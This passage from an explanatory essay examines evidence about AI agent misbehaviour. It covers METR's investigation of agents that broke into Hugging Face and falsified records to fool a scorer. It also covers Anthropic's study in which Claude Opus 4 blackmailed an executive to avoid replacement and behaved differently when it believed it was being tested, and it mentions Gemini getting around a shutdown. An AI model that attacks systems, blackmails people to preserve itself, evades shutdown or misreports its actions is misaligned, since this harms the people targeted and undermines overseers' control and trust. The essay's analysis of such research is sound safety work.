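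The agents also did not appear to want to harm Hugging Face. One agent that coordinated much of the work hoped that the company's systems might be connected to the tasks' targets. It asked others to look for a connection, and when they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted to damage Hugging Face would have had no reason to lose interest. This evidence is weak because the agent's record ends shortly afterwards, and the agent may have run out of time.

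Part of the harm was a means and part was a side effect, as with the trolley on the looped track. The agents needed to break in and read private data, so they intended that as a means. They had no use for the cost and disruption to Hugging Face, which are better described as side effects.

METR reports that agents also joined partly out of a general inclination to help their peers. They may have taken one another's requests as instructions, and one researcher noted that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in some situations. Of 533 agents that had been active on the main message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. METR also describes one agent in a similar position that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

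The agents' reasoning is better evidence here than that of a suspect who expects an investigation. Many of the agents were interested in falsifying the record of their actions to fool the scorer but seemed uninterested in altering their reasoning, apparently because they thought the scorer wouldn't read it. METR is not sure why they assumed this.

METR's evidence has other weaknesses. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they delegated much of the reading to AI agents. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the attackers. METR found that the AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and worries that their summaries were too charitable. One summary failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. About 7% of the transcripts also contained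 falsified entries, although all the ones METR found were small and obvious tests. OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information, but METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where its report notes an omission.

### When a model says that a situation is real

Researchers can study a model's written view of its situation more easily when they can collect hundreds of examples. In Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment*, Claude Opus 4 managed email for a fictional company and discovered that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut it down and replace it. It often tried to blackmail him. In one version, which the researchers ran 500 times, they told the model to first consider whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment.

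| What the model said | Share of runs | Blackmailed |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is real | 21.4% | 55.1% |
| This is an evaluation | 64.8% | 6.5% |
| No clear view | 13.8% | – |

The researchers sorted the runs afterwards by whether the model had said the situation was real, so the results don't establish that believing the consequences are real makes the model behave worse. A model already inclined towards blackmail might describe the situation as real because that makes blackmail worth attempting. Something else, such as treating the emails as a story to act out, might produce both the statement and the blackmail. Anthropic also cautions that a model's stated reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its action, and that Anthropic cannot be sure what the model believed.

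Asking the model whether the situation was real or an evaluation also seems to have changed what it did. About 59 runs in which it said "real" and 21 in which it said "evaluation" ended in blackmail. Even if every run in which it gave no clear view also ended in blackmail, the overall rate would be at most 30%. Without the question, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it faced replacement alone, and in 96% when its assigned goal also conflicted with the company's plans. Anthropic suggests that models may normally assume a situation is real unless someone asks. If so, adding the question to find out what a model believes changes the belief.

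Researchers could instead tell the model in a randomly chosen half of the runs that the situation is real, and in the other half that it is a test. This would randomize the message, but not whether the model believed it. Telling a model that a situation is real might even make it suspicious, since real employers seldom say so.

Believing that a situation is a test doesn't always make a model behave better. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed less when it called the situation an evaluation. In the 2026 incidents, however, the belief that everything was simulated made real attacks seem harmless, and Gemini's suspicion that it was in a puzzle gave it a reason to get around the shutdown. What a model does in a suspected test depends on what it thinks the test rewards. An examiner would seem likely to mark down blackmail, but the goal of a hacking exercise is to break into the target. An observer therefore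 needs to know what kind of test the model had in mind, not just whether it thought the situation was real or an evaluation.

### What else changes in a rerun

In the same study, Anthropic removed both possible motives for blackmail, the threat of replacement and the conflict of goals, and none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. This is good evidence that the models used blackmail to avoid replacement or protect a goal, not merely because they had the chance.

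The researchers used a similar control to rule out confusion in a more extreme and highly artificial scenario, where a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. They excluded any model that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of runs when it had no reason to want him dead, since such a model had probably misunderstood the situation. Most of the ten remaining models cancelled it at least some of the time when they had a motive. These models probably didn't misunderstand the alert, although they may still have suspected a test.

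Clearer instructions made less difference than they had with the shutdowns. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage and not to disclose confidential information, blackmail fell from 96% to 37%, and leaks to a rival company fell from 96% to 75%. An agent that had only been unsure of the rules should have stopped. But other parts of the prompt still gave the model reasons to blackmail and leak. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment* reports an informal test by Wyatt Walls in which the self-preservation result seemed to depend on a single line of the prompt. One response was that the line's meaning was fairly obvious. If so, the model may have believed that the prompt's writer wanted it to protect itself, and removing the line would change that belief as well as the model's goal.

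Rajamanoharan and Nanda's clearest instructions also changed more than one thing. They gave shutdown priority and told Gemini to keep asking for the next problem, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing this was how to accept the shutdown. They probably also made Gemini less likely to suspect a hidden puzzle. Any of these changes could explain the jump from 84% to 100%. Separate runs could test them one at a time, for example by explaining what compliance requires without saying which instruction comes first.

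Investigators can also look for a cause in how developers trained the model. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants outside researchers to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether an agent would have done worse in other circumstances. Both questions were outside the scope of METR's own investigation at OpenAI. METR also couldn't rerun the model behind about 95% of the attackers, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR therefore couldn't test whether that model would still attack if told how the scoring really worked.
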